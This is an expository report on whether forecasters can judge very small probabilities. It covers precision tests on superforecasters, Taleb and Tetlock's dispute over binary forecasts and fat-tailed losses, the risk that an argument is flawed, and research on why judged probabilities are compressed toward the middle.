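In an earlier test by the same team, rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. Mellers and colleagues infer from this that superforecasters can make at least a dozen distinctions. Rounding to the nearest 5% produced no loss that the team reported as significant, but the last digit can still be informative. Someone torn between 10% and 15% may write 12% because she leans toward 10%, and rounding then removes a little information. A loss that small is very hard to detect with a few hundred questions.

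### Is rounding a good test?

Critics on forecasting forums have made the more basic complaint that rounding is the wrong way to measure precision. With equal bins, the difference between 51% and 54% counts the same as the difference between 96% and 99%, though in odds the first is a factor of 1.1 and the second a factor of four. Rounding 50.4% to 50% is harmless, but rounding 0.4% to 0% turns an unlikely event into an impossible one. Any measure built on equal bins will therefore be worst at the end of the scale that matters for rare events. Eleven equal bins are each about nine points wide, so the lowest one contains 8%, 1%, 0.1% and one in a million.

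Rounding can also improve a forecast by luck. If a forecaster says 75%, rounding moves it to 77%, and the event happens, her score improves. Over thousands of questions these effects cancel out, but in a small sample they make the score rise and fall as the bins get wider. Very coarse rounding also moves all forecasts toward the middle of the scale, which improves the scores of forecasters who did worse than guessing.

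One remedy is to round log-odds instead of percentages, which would at least keep 1% and 0.1% in different bins. A more ambitious proposal is to convert each forecast to log-odds, add noise (a random number as likely to be positive as negative), convert the result back to a probability and score it. Averaging the scores over many repetitions shows how much that amount of noise worsens them. The rationale is that a little noise should be enough to worsen the score of a forecaster whose numbers are precise. The measure of precision is therefore the smallest amount of noise that makes the score noticeably worse, expressed in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

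In an informal trial of this method, log scores worsened steadily as the noise increased, without the jumps that rounding caused. Noise noticeably worsened the scores of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets at lower levels than it did for forecasts from its surveys, so the market forecasts counted as more precise. Forecasts from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, came out about equally precise. But on small sets of made-up forecasts, different ways of searching for the threshold gave different answers, and nobody has a principled way to say when a score has become "noticeably" worse.

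The method has a deeper problem. Let x be the log-odds of a forecast. The log score is ln(1 + eˣ) if the event doesn't happen and ln(1 + eˣ) − x if it does. Noise that averages zero in log-odds doesn't change the average of x, so it worsens the expected score only through ln(1 + eˣ), which is the same whatever the outcome. For example, if noise is equally likely to double or halve the odds of a 1% forecast, moving it to about 2% or 0.5%, the expected log score worsens by about 0.0025 whether or not the event happens. The expected score of someone who picked forecasts at random would therefore worsen by the same amount as that of a superforecaster who gave the same numbers. The steady decline that makes the method attractive follows from the formula and isn't evidence that the forecaster knew anything.

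Errors in the odds also worsen the score least at small probabilities, where precision matters most for this report. The same doubling or halving of the odds worsens the score by 0.059 at 50%, about 24 times as much as at 1%. Rounding does compare forecasts with what happened, but a better test for small probabilities would be to shuffle all the forecasts between 0% and 5% among their questions and see whether the scores got worse. If they didn't, the forecasters' choice of 1% for one event and 4% for another would have carried no information.

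### From a few percent to a tenth of a percent

Even with that test, the tournament's data could not show whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%. The smallest number above zero that forecasters could enter was 1%, so someone who believed the probability was 0.1% had to enter 0% or 1%. Of all forecasts, 19% were 0% or 100%, and nobody knows how many of the people who entered 0% meant "impossible" and how many meant "well under 1%". When Friedman and colleagues used the log score, they had to change every 0% to 1% to avoid infinite penalties, which erased any remaining distinction.

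There is still a reasonable argument for extending their result to smaller probabilities. A superforecaster who can use eleven bins can tell forecasts around 45% from forecasts around 55%, which differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the odds. Between 0.1% and 1%, the odds differ by a factor of about ten. If errors in log-odds were about the same size across the scale, forecasters would notice a tenfold difference far more easily than many of the differences they demonstrably detect.

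But that assumption is doubtful. A forecaster predicting a close election can adjust her estimate a little in response to polls, news and other people's predictions. For an event that has happened twice in fifty years, or never, her estimate depends largely on which past cases she chooses to count, and two sensible choices can easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten. We can't infer how well the superforecasters would choose those cases from their skill at weighing news about close elections.

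The tournament's questions were also short-term. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed, and about one forecast in eight was a lay-up by the article's definition, which also includes forecasts of 95% or more. When little time remains, the short deadline is much of the reason a probability falls to 1%. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a war over the next thirty years cannot rely on a short deadline, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot describe the value of precision in forecasts of events several years away.

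## The case that a forecasting record says little about rare events

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the question writers for IARPA's forecasting tournaments looked for events they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, because very easy and very hard questions don't show who forecasts well. Superforecasters therefore earned their reputation on questions mostly about events that did not seem improbable at the outset, and their skill may not extend to rare events such as pandemics or great-power wars.

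Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, is the best-known sceptic on this point. He objects that forecasters in tournaments predict whether an event will happen, while the harm depends on how big the event is.

### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended losses

A question about whether a war will start has two possible answers, but the number of people the war kills can take almost any value. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) argues that someone can be good at forecasting whether events will happen and know little about how large their effects will be. He gives the example of a trader who says the market will probably go up but has bet on a fall. These positions are consistent if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. The average change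 is then a fall of 1.1%, so the trader's bet makes money in the long run.

How badly a yes-or-no forecast can mislead depends on how the losses are distributed. Most losses above a high threshold are only just above it under a normal distribution (the bell curve), but some are many times the threshold under a fat-tailed one. The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/x^α. A lower α, called the tail index, means a fatter tail.

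Suppose a forecaster says every year that a country's flood losses have a 1% chance of exceeding $1 billion, and over a very long period they do so in one year out of a hundred. Her calibration is perfect. An official who multiplies 1% by $1 billion will expect these floods to cost an average of $10 million a year. But Taleb shows that under a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the average loss in the years that pass the threshold is α/(α−1) times the threshold:

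| Distribution of losses | Average loss in years above $1 billion | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | $1.15 billion | $11.5 million |
| Pareto, α = 3 | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | $7.25 billion | $72.5 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.05 | $21 billion | $210 million |
| Pareto, α = 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

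The 1% forecast is right in every row and would get the same score in each. The official's $10 million is nearly right in the first row but more than seven times too low when α is 1.16, which matches the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land.

The probability of an event can even fall while the expected loss from it rises. Taleb takes a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values, and increases its spread while holding its mean fixed. By his formulas, raising the spread parameter from 0.5 to 2 cuts the chance of exceeding the mean from 40% to 16%, but raises those outcomes' share of the total from 60% to 84%. An insurer who covered only losses above the mean would therefore pay out more in total, despite getting fewer claims.

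Taleb gives examples from finance in which people lose money despite correct forecasts. In 2007 Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate, but its bets gained from a mild decline and lost from a severe one. It lost $10 billion even though it was right about the crisis. Taleb also describes a simplified contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price movement. A week with five movements of 1 and two of 0 earns 2, while a week with six movements of 0 and one of 5 loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so a forecast that the average would stay below 1 is correct both times.

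### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) accept that yes-or-no forecasts are largely immune to extreme surprises and model errors. But they warn that most real exposures are open-ended, and that hedging them with yes-or-no bets can be disastrous. Their best example, in an extract Hedge Fund Alpha republished as *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is that a few observers in the early twentieth century foresaw a war among Europe's great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million people.

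Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what this means for forecasting tournaments. In 2022 Taleb and two other co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade", because they thought it presented sports-like contests as a way to measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that measuring extreme risks was never the aim. The intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the project supplied them. They compare dismissing the project for failing to predict catastrophes to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

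They also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested whether their selection and training produce teams that can handle extreme risks. They agree that, for a war that might kill millions, forecasters should give a full probability distribution over outcomes, and organisers should use scoring rules, such as the log score, that heavily penalise missed rare events.

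The main counterargument from Tetlock and colleagues is that Taleb also needs probabilities. He recommends strong precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, but he accepts that some alarms are frivolous and limits his advice to fat-tailed processes in which harm multiplies. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can recognise a frivolous alarm without at least tacitly judging how likely the disaster is. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology. They also ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

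Tetlock and colleagues present the two programmes as complementary, with forecasters improving the probabilities and policymakers deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. By their rough figures, superforecasters who caught half of all real threats would also raise alarms in 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. These rates assume events with chances between 10% and 90%. If they also held when only one case in a thousand was a real threat, superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for every threat they caught, and ordinary forecasters about 620. Halving the false alarms is useful, but officials would probably soon ignore either system.

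In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues reject the proposed reconciliation and deny that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary. The 2013 paper's abstract partly supports them, since it stresses how badly yes-or-no bets capture real exposures, though it doesn't call tournaments useless. They accept yes-or-no forecasts for sports and elections, where outcomes are binary and there are plenty of results to test forecasters against. But they doubt that refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. That doubt is fair for such a small difference, but it doesn't answer Tetlock's question about 1% and 10%.

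Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his strategies for hedging against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single track record can't support a general claim, and asked why superforecasters needed public and charitable money if their forecasts were so good.

Their mathematical argument starts from a formula for expected loss. If P(K) is the chance that losses exceed a threshold K, the expected loss from events above K is K × P(K) plus the integral of P(x) for all x above K, which adds up the chances of exceeding every higher threshold. With a fat tail, the second part can be much larger than the first. They conclude that skill at predicting P(K) gives "no information" about the expected loss.

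This goes too far. The second part can't be negative, so the expected loss is at least K × P(K). With the same threshold and tail index, a 1% chance implies ten times the expected loss of a 0.1% chance. The second part also consists entirely of probabilities, so a forecaster who knew the chance of exceeding every threshold would know the expected loss exactly.

Taleb's objection is still partly about small probabilities, because much of the expected loss can come from very rare events. In the flood example with a tail index of 1.16, almost half of the expected loss comes from years in which losses exceed $100 billion, and such years occur about once in 21,000 years. A forecaster who has shown that she can distinguish a 20% chance from a 30% chance has not shown that she can judge probabilities that small.

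Taleb and colleagues also show that under a Pareto distribution, a small error in the probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the event. If the tail index were 0.5, and pandemics had a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, they would have a 0.1% chance of killing more than 100 million. A forecaster who couldn't tell those two probabilities apart would be uncertain about the death toll by a factor of a hundred.

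They say the tail index is well below 1 for pandemics and below 1 for wars, which makes the expected number of deaths infinite. That can't literally be true, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive, but Taleb treats such a distant ceiling as if it weren't there. Human extinction is unusual because its death toll is the ceiling. If we count only people alive at the time, a yes-or-no question captures extinction much better than it captures "a war" or "a pandemic".

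### Sparse data, unsuitable comparisons and wrong models

Taleb and colleagues want risk analysts to study the whole distribution, using methods such as extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest losses on record. Data for these methods are also scarce. Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that analysts must first decide how large a loss has to be to count as extreme. A low cut-off gives them more cases, but many of these are ordinary losses that provide little information about the tail, while a high cut-off leaves very few cases from which to estimate the tail index. An error of 0.11 in the index can almost triple the expected loss, as the table of flood losses shows.

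Goodwin and Wright accept that some small probabilities can be calculated. Under the rules of the British lottery of the time, for example, a set of numbers had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning. Where there are no such rules, forecasters have to count past cases, and a novel event such as the Gulf Stream stopping has none. Defining the event more broadly produces more cases but makes them less like the one in question.

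Even a long record may be a poor guide, because conditions may have changed since. It is also likely to leave out the worst events because they are rare, so people who rely on it may treat those events as impossible.

A wrong model can distort a forecast as much as missing data can. Many financial models assume that changes in share prices follow a normal distribution. Goodwin and Wright note that under this assumption, the crash of October 1987 was a fall of 20 standard deviations. A normal distribution would produce a fall that large once in several billion lifetimes of the universe, so it is far more likely that the assumption was wrong.

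Expert judgment can help when data are scarce, but experts need feedback to develop good judgment. Weather forecasters get feedback every day, and their probabilities are excellent. Life insurance underwriters may wait twenty years to learn that they misjudged a customer, and in one study they did little better than lay people. Their employers had trained them by checking whether their judgments matched those of senior underwriters, whose own feedback was just as slow. Someone who estimates the chance of a nuclear accident may never get feedback.

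Goodwin and Wright see some promise in event trees, which break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. People struggle to distinguish 0.00001 from 0.0000001, but with an event tree they may not have to. Suppose a reactor overheats only if the mains power fails, the backup generator fails and the operators don't restore cooling in time. If the chances are 1 in 50, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. An engineer can estimate each of the three chances from experience without having a feel for 1 in 10,000.

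The result is accurate only if the tree is. The 1 in 20 has to be the chance that the generator fails when the mains power has already failed. If the storms that cut the power also flood the generator half the time, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000, ten times higher. An analyst who never considered flooding won't find this mistake by checking her multiplication.

Other methods also depend on somebody thinking of the danger. Traders can't bet on an event in a prediction market until someone writes a contract for it. One of the two authors ran a scenario-planning exercise for a large European bank a few months before the American mortgage crisis. The directors showed no awareness of the possible causes of such a crisis, and the bank was considering lending more to risky borrowers.

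Goodwin and Wright conclude that organisations should protect themselves with spare capacity and flexible plans, or bring in people to challenge their assumptions. But they reviewed methods and did not test how well forecasters estimate rare events. Protection also costs money, and they admit that the literature on preparing for every possible crisis offers no systematic way to decide which crises deserve the most attention. Tetlock and colleagues would say that making this decision requires estimating probabilities.

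### The chance that the argument is wrong

The flooded generator is an example of a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report calculates the chance of a catastrophe, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

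P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't.

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 10%. The first part of the formula gives 0.1% × 95%, or 0.095%, and the second gives 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. The total is about 0.6%, six times the original estimate. Cutting the argument's estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the total only to 0.51%.

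Ignoring the possibility that the argument is wrong would barely affect a forecaster's score in a tournament. If the argument had put the chance at 30%, with everything else unchanged, the total probability, allowing for error, would be 29%. A forecaster who ignored this would be off by one percentage point, which adds 0.0001 to her expected Brier score. She could have an excellent record on mid-range questions and still be wrong by a factor of six when she forecasts 0.1%.

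Ord and colleagues collect evidence that serious errors are common. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. These figures come from very different activities, so they don't determine the error rate for any particular risk assessment, but they suggest that an error rate of one in a billion is very optimistic.

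The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. The 10% in the example is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the value is 1%, the total is about 0.15%, and if it is 0.1% or less, the possibility of a flaw doesn't raise the estimate at all. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for particle accelerators, but argue that when a report's figure is extremely low, practically any other value will be higher. However, a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the real risk may be even lower than the report's figure.

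Their own main case illustrates this. Before an American collider opened, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year. After the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the calculation had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The physicists' reasoning was unsound, but the danger was, as far as anyone can tell, even smaller than the limit they had calculated.

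A critic of longtermist arguments makes a related complaint in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, though not about this formula. The critic objects to people who give an implausible claim a probability of, say, 1% without much new evidence and then rely on the high stakes to justify their conclusion. The same objection applies to someone who puts 10% into the formula without giving a reason.

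A sensible value for P(X|not A) is the probability one would have given X without the argument. If similar events happen 10% of the time, 10% is reasonable, and a forecaster who says 0.1% needs to be very sure of her reasons for going so far below the base rate. An accelerator destroying the Earth has no such base rate, and the starting probability should be far lower.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two separate arguments each support 0.1%, and each has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If the risk is 10% when every argument is unsound, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from about 0.6% to about 0.12%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using several independent arguments. The study argues that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would probably keep an electric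 charge, and that, even if neither claim held, such black holes would have destroyed dense stars long ago if they were dangerous. But two forecasters who have read the same reports and counted the same past cases don't provide two independent arguments, even if both say 0.1%.

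## Why judged probabilities are pulled toward the middle

When people judge probabilities instead of calculating them, they tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of common ones. A better question might recover what they believe if only the numbers they report are compressed in this way, but they need better information if the beliefs themselves are compressed.

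### Judged frequencies of causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well Americans could estimate the number of people in the country who died each year from each of 41 causes, ranging from botulism (about two deaths) to heart disease (738,000). They told 40 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and another 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups then estimated the deaths from every other cause.

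| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate (told 50,000) | Average estimate (told 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

These averages are geometric means, which come from averaging the logarithms of the estimates. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the two groups' average estimates for heart disease were only about 68 and 244 times their estimates for botulism.

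The estimates were drawn toward the middle of the list, which was far below 50%. The first group tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year, a yearly chance of 1 in 256,000, and to underestimate more common causes. Even heart disease killed only 0.36% of the population each year, and both groups greatly underestimated it. So whether people overestimate a small probability depends on what else they are judging at the time.

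Compression was also strongest among the rarest causes. On the curve Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted to the first group's estimates, the tenfold difference between 10 and 100 deaths shrank to less than twofold, while the tenfold difference between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths shrank only to about 4.6-fold.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether people can tell 1% from 0.1%. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Participants said which cause was more common and how many times as common it was. In the ten pairs where one cause was about ten times as common as the other, an average of 73% of the students and 81% of the League members chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

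Rarity made little difference to how well students could tell which of two causes of death was more common. Botulism killed about twice as many people as vitamin poisoning, and 68% of students knew it was more common. Heart disease also killed about twice as many people as cancer, but only 55% knew that. So people have some idea of the order even among risks of about one in 100 million, but they are much worse at judging the size of the gap. Asthma killed over 900 times as many people as botulism, and the students' average answer was 1.5 times.

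Much of the compression for causes of death seems to come from what people know, rather than from a reluctance to write extreme numbers. Lichtenstein and colleagues tested for such reluctance by repeating the task with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations. A tenfold increase in the true ratio raised the League members' average answer about fivefold for causes of death. Among students, it raised the average answer about sevenfold for occupations and slightly more than tenfold for words. People were evidently willing to say that one thing was thousands of times more common than another when they had plenty of experience with both.

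But the reported number also depends on how the question is asked. The students who started from 50,000 gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than those who started from 1,000. Both groups presumably knew equally little about botulism, so the gap between their estimates of 379 and 88 deaths must come mostly from the figure they were given. The word task also began with a pair that had a much larger ratio than the first pair of causes of death, and this may have encouraged larger answers throughout that task.

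Lichtenstein and colleagues also concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes, perhaps because of newspaper coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed their data and two replications and found reliable evidence of this bias only in the original data. This result doesn't count against compression, because he compared rankings, which compression doesn't change.

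### The log-odds model

Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found very similar distortions of probability and frequency in perception, movement and reasoning. Their model is a straight line in log-odds:

logit(stated) = g × logit(true) + (1 − g) × logit(anchor)

The anchor is the probability at which the stated and true values agree. The slope, g, determines how far other answers move toward or away from it. If g is 1, there is no distortion, and if g is 0, people give the anchor every time. Values between 0 and 1 compress answers toward the anchor, while values above 1 make them too extreme.

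Take a slope of 0.5 and an anchor of 30%. The log-odds of 1% are −4.60 and those of 30% are −0.85. Half of each adds up to −2.72, which converts back to a probability of about 6%. Other probabilities change as follows:

| True probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.65% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 66% |

The tenfold difference between 0.1% and 1% shrinks to about threefold, but the order survives. (Choices between gambles often follow a similar curve, although the weight a person gives a probability in a choice isn't the same thing as her belief about it.)

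Compression can appear even when people have just seen the frequencies they are judging, so biased news coverage can't explain every case of it. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a sequence of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, although a few did the opposite.

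If the distortion were stable, anyone who knew the slope and anchor could reverse it:

logit(true) = [logit(stated) − (1 − g) × logit(anchor)] / g

With the values above, the correction turns a stated 2% back into 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the slope and anchor. If the analyst thinks the slope is 0.6 when it is really 0.5, she will get 0.27%. If she has the right slope but thinks the anchor is 10%, she will get 0.38%. Rounding adds uncertainty too, since a forecaster who writes 2% might have had anything from 1.5% to 2.5% in mind, which becomes a range of about 0.05% to 0.15% after correction.

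The slope and anchor are also not fixed. Zhang and Maloney report in *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) that experimenters can change the slope and the intercept of the line. One reason may be that perception adapts to its surroundings. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* explains that this adaptation can make one thing that is five times as large as another look ten times as large in one setting and twice as large in another. An analyst would therefore need to estimate the distortion from similar questions answered by the same person, but will rarely have enough of them for events with a 0.1% chance.

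A later version of the model, in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, assumes that people can represent only a limited range of log-odds. If so, probabilities below that range would all feel about the same, and no formula could separate them afterwards. This might explain why the students' estimates were so compressed among the rarest causes of death, though an experiment on causes of death can't show that the limit is the reason.

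### Random error

Random error can pull judged probabilities toward the middle even in someone with no tendency to favour it. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that the same judgments can look too cautious or too extreme, depending on how researchers group them.

The same mistakes can make a forecaster's probabilities look compressed or too extreme, depending on how the events are grouped. Suppose half the events she considers have a 1% chance and half have a 10% chance, and she mistakes one kind for the other a fifth of the time. On average she gives the 1% events 2.8% and the 10% events 8.2%, so her forecasts look compressed when events are grouped by their true chance. But a fifth of the events she gave 1% really have a 10% chance, so about 2.8% of that group will happen, as will about 8.2% of the events she gave 10%. Her forecasts therefore look too extreme when events are grouped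 by forecast.

Psychologists who know the true frequencies of events usually group judgments by those frequencies. Tournament organisers don't know the true probabilities, so they group forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. A person who judges the same way in both settings could therefore overestimate rare events in an experiment and seem overconfident about them in a tournament.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, found this reversal with causes of death. They asked 45 people in Germany to estimate the number of deaths from each cause on the American list. When they used the actual frequencies to predict the estimates, people seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. When they used the estimates to predict the actual frequencies, the pattern reversed.

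Hertwig and colleagues also tested whether the scatter in these estimates could explain people's mistakes when choosing the more common of two causes. They used it to predict how many people would choose wrongly in each of the 106 pairs, and the predictions correlated at 0.84 with the actual numbers. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, so carelessness probably wasn't the main problem. They conclude that random error explains a substantial part of the misjudgments but not all of them, because the two curves weren't fully symmetrical.

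The American averages also seem too far off for random error alone to explain. If each student were as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, most of these errors would cancel out in a geometric mean, but the first group's average for heart disease was 28 times too low. Random error is a better explanation for botulism, because the true figure is two deaths and nobody can estimate fewer than zero, which leaves far more room to err upward than downward.

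Averaging removes random error if done on the right scale. Someone might believe an event has a 1% chance, but randomly multiply or divide the odds by ten when reporting it. She will write about 9.2% half the time and 0.1% the other half. The average of these percentages is 4.6%, but averaging the log-odds gives 1%. On a scale that allows only whole percentages, the low report becomes 0%, whose log-odds are minus infinity, so averaging the log-odds fails.

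Averaging also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If a thousand people all move their estimates halfway toward the same anchor, the average will have little random error, but it will still be shifted halfway toward the anchor.

### Caution and the size of minorities

A forecaster who knows that her information is unreliable should move her forecasts toward the middle. In the example with 1% and 10% events, she would do better to write 2.8% when she is inclined to write 1%, and 8.2% when inclined to write 10%. Her forecasts would then be calibrated, though more compressed than before relative to the true chances. An analyst who tried to correct her 2.8% back to 1% would make the forecast worse.

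So compression isn't always a mistake. A forecaster who adjusts her estimates this way has sensibly come to believe that events that look like 1% events happen more than 1% of the time, and she would need better evidence to go lower. Hertwig and colleagues mention this kind of adjustment as a possible reason for the remaining distortion in their data.

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, use a similar idea to explain why people misjudge the make-up of their own countries. Americans greatly overestimate the share of the population that is Muslim, Latino, gay or immigrant, and underestimate the share that is white or Christian. Landy and colleagues analysed two datasets covering 14 countries and found that the errors closely resembled those people make when they estimate proportions in laboratories. In their view, most of the error arises because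 people who are unsure of a proportion shift their estimate toward a more moderate value. Many commentators instead blame prejudice or the media.

In *Bias in the Self-Knowledge of Global Communities*, Brower and Landy (2018) examine the same pattern across countries. If they are right, someone who says that 20% of her neighbours belong to a group whose true share is 5% may have a fairly good sense that the group is small, and her answer is poor evidence that she has been misled about that group in particular.

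But general compression can't explain every such error. In *The Parties in Our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2018) found that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was 6%, and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when only 2% did. With a slope of 0.5 and an anchor of 30%, the model would turn 6% into 14% and 2% into 9%. People's answers were far higher, and they gave the higher estimate for the smaller share, which no single positive slope and anchor can produce. Ahler and Sood's experiments suggest that people really hold these beliefs, and that stereotypes about the parties are responsible.

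Both explanations are probably partly true. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* describes research in which people judged how many of the faces they saw belonged to a less common group. They overestimated the less common group whether it was white or Black, but the error was larger when it was Black. Reversing a general distortion would remove the error common to both cases but leave the extra error for Black faces.

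### Equal shares and vivid parts

The anchor may come from the list of possible answers. Fox and Clemen (2005) argued that people start by giving each listed outcome an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. On this account, people start at 50% on a yes-or-no question and at 10% on a question with ten options.

The anchor can matter a great deal for a rare event. In the log-odds model with a slope of 0.5, a forecaster with the same information would give an event with a true chance of 1% a probability of about 9% if the anchor is 50%, and about 3% if it is 10%. Yes-or-no questions, the standard format in forecasting tournaments, have the 50% anchor.

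Fox and Clemen tested their account by dividing the same possibilities into different sets of options, and people's probabilities moved toward an equal share for each option in the set they saw. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. A skilled forecaster can also start from a base rate instead of equal shares. Where the effect remains, an analyst should be able to recover part of the forecaster's underlying judgment, because the analyst knows how many options she saw and can test how her answers change with a different list.

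The description of an event can also raise its judged probability by bringing to mind particular ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994) built this into support theory, where the support for a description is the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. If s(A) is the support for hypothesis A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]. Breaking A into parts tends to increase its support, even when the parts together describe the same event.

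In one study, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. Others judged the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%. These add up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes".

This effect, called unpacking, differs from compression because it can push a probability above 50% as easily as it can push one up from zero. But it may often inflate small probabilities. For example, it is easy to picture a nuclear war starting through a false alarm, a border clash or a coup, while a year without nuclear war has no comparable list of vivid scenarios.

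The equal-shares account and support theory both predict that people will give an event a higher total probability when it is divided into more parts, but for different reasons. If dividing the event works by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten, it should have little effect on someone who already has them all in mind, whereas an equal-shares starting point would still affect that person. Fox and Clemen found that forgotten possibilities couldn't fully explain their results, so the equal-shares effect seems to be real, though both effects could operate at once.

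Unpacking is the hardest effect to reconcile with the idea that a forecaster has a belief and then reports it well or badly. She may have no settled probability for nuclear war until someone asks, and two descriptions of it may lead her to form different ones. The higher probability isn't always wrong. The longer description improves her judgment if it reminds her of a serious danger she had overlooked, but worsens it if it only makes familiar dangers more vivid. An analyst can't tell which has happened from the two numbers alone.

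### "Fifty-fifty"

Some people write 50% when they have no probability in mind. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found a suspicious number of answers at exactly 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. They argue that these people were using "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense of having no idea. The excess appeared when people could write in any number, and disappeared when they chose from a scale with explicit options. People who really believed the chance was 50% should have given that answer in both formats.

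A few people who answer 50% because they don't know can make a whole group appear to compress its estimates. Suppose 90 people out of 100 correctly say that a risk is 1%, and the other ten write 50%. The average is 5.9%. If the true risk is 0.1%, and again 90 people get it right and ten write 50%, the average is 5.1%. The averages are close even though the risks differ tenfold and 90% of the group reported both correctly. The medians still differ tenfold, and would as long as fewer than half the group wrote 50%.

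The analyst can't correct these ten answers by reversing the log-odds formula, because there was never a small probability for the formula to distort. Averaging more answers of the same kind won't help either. She can at best identify them. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances.

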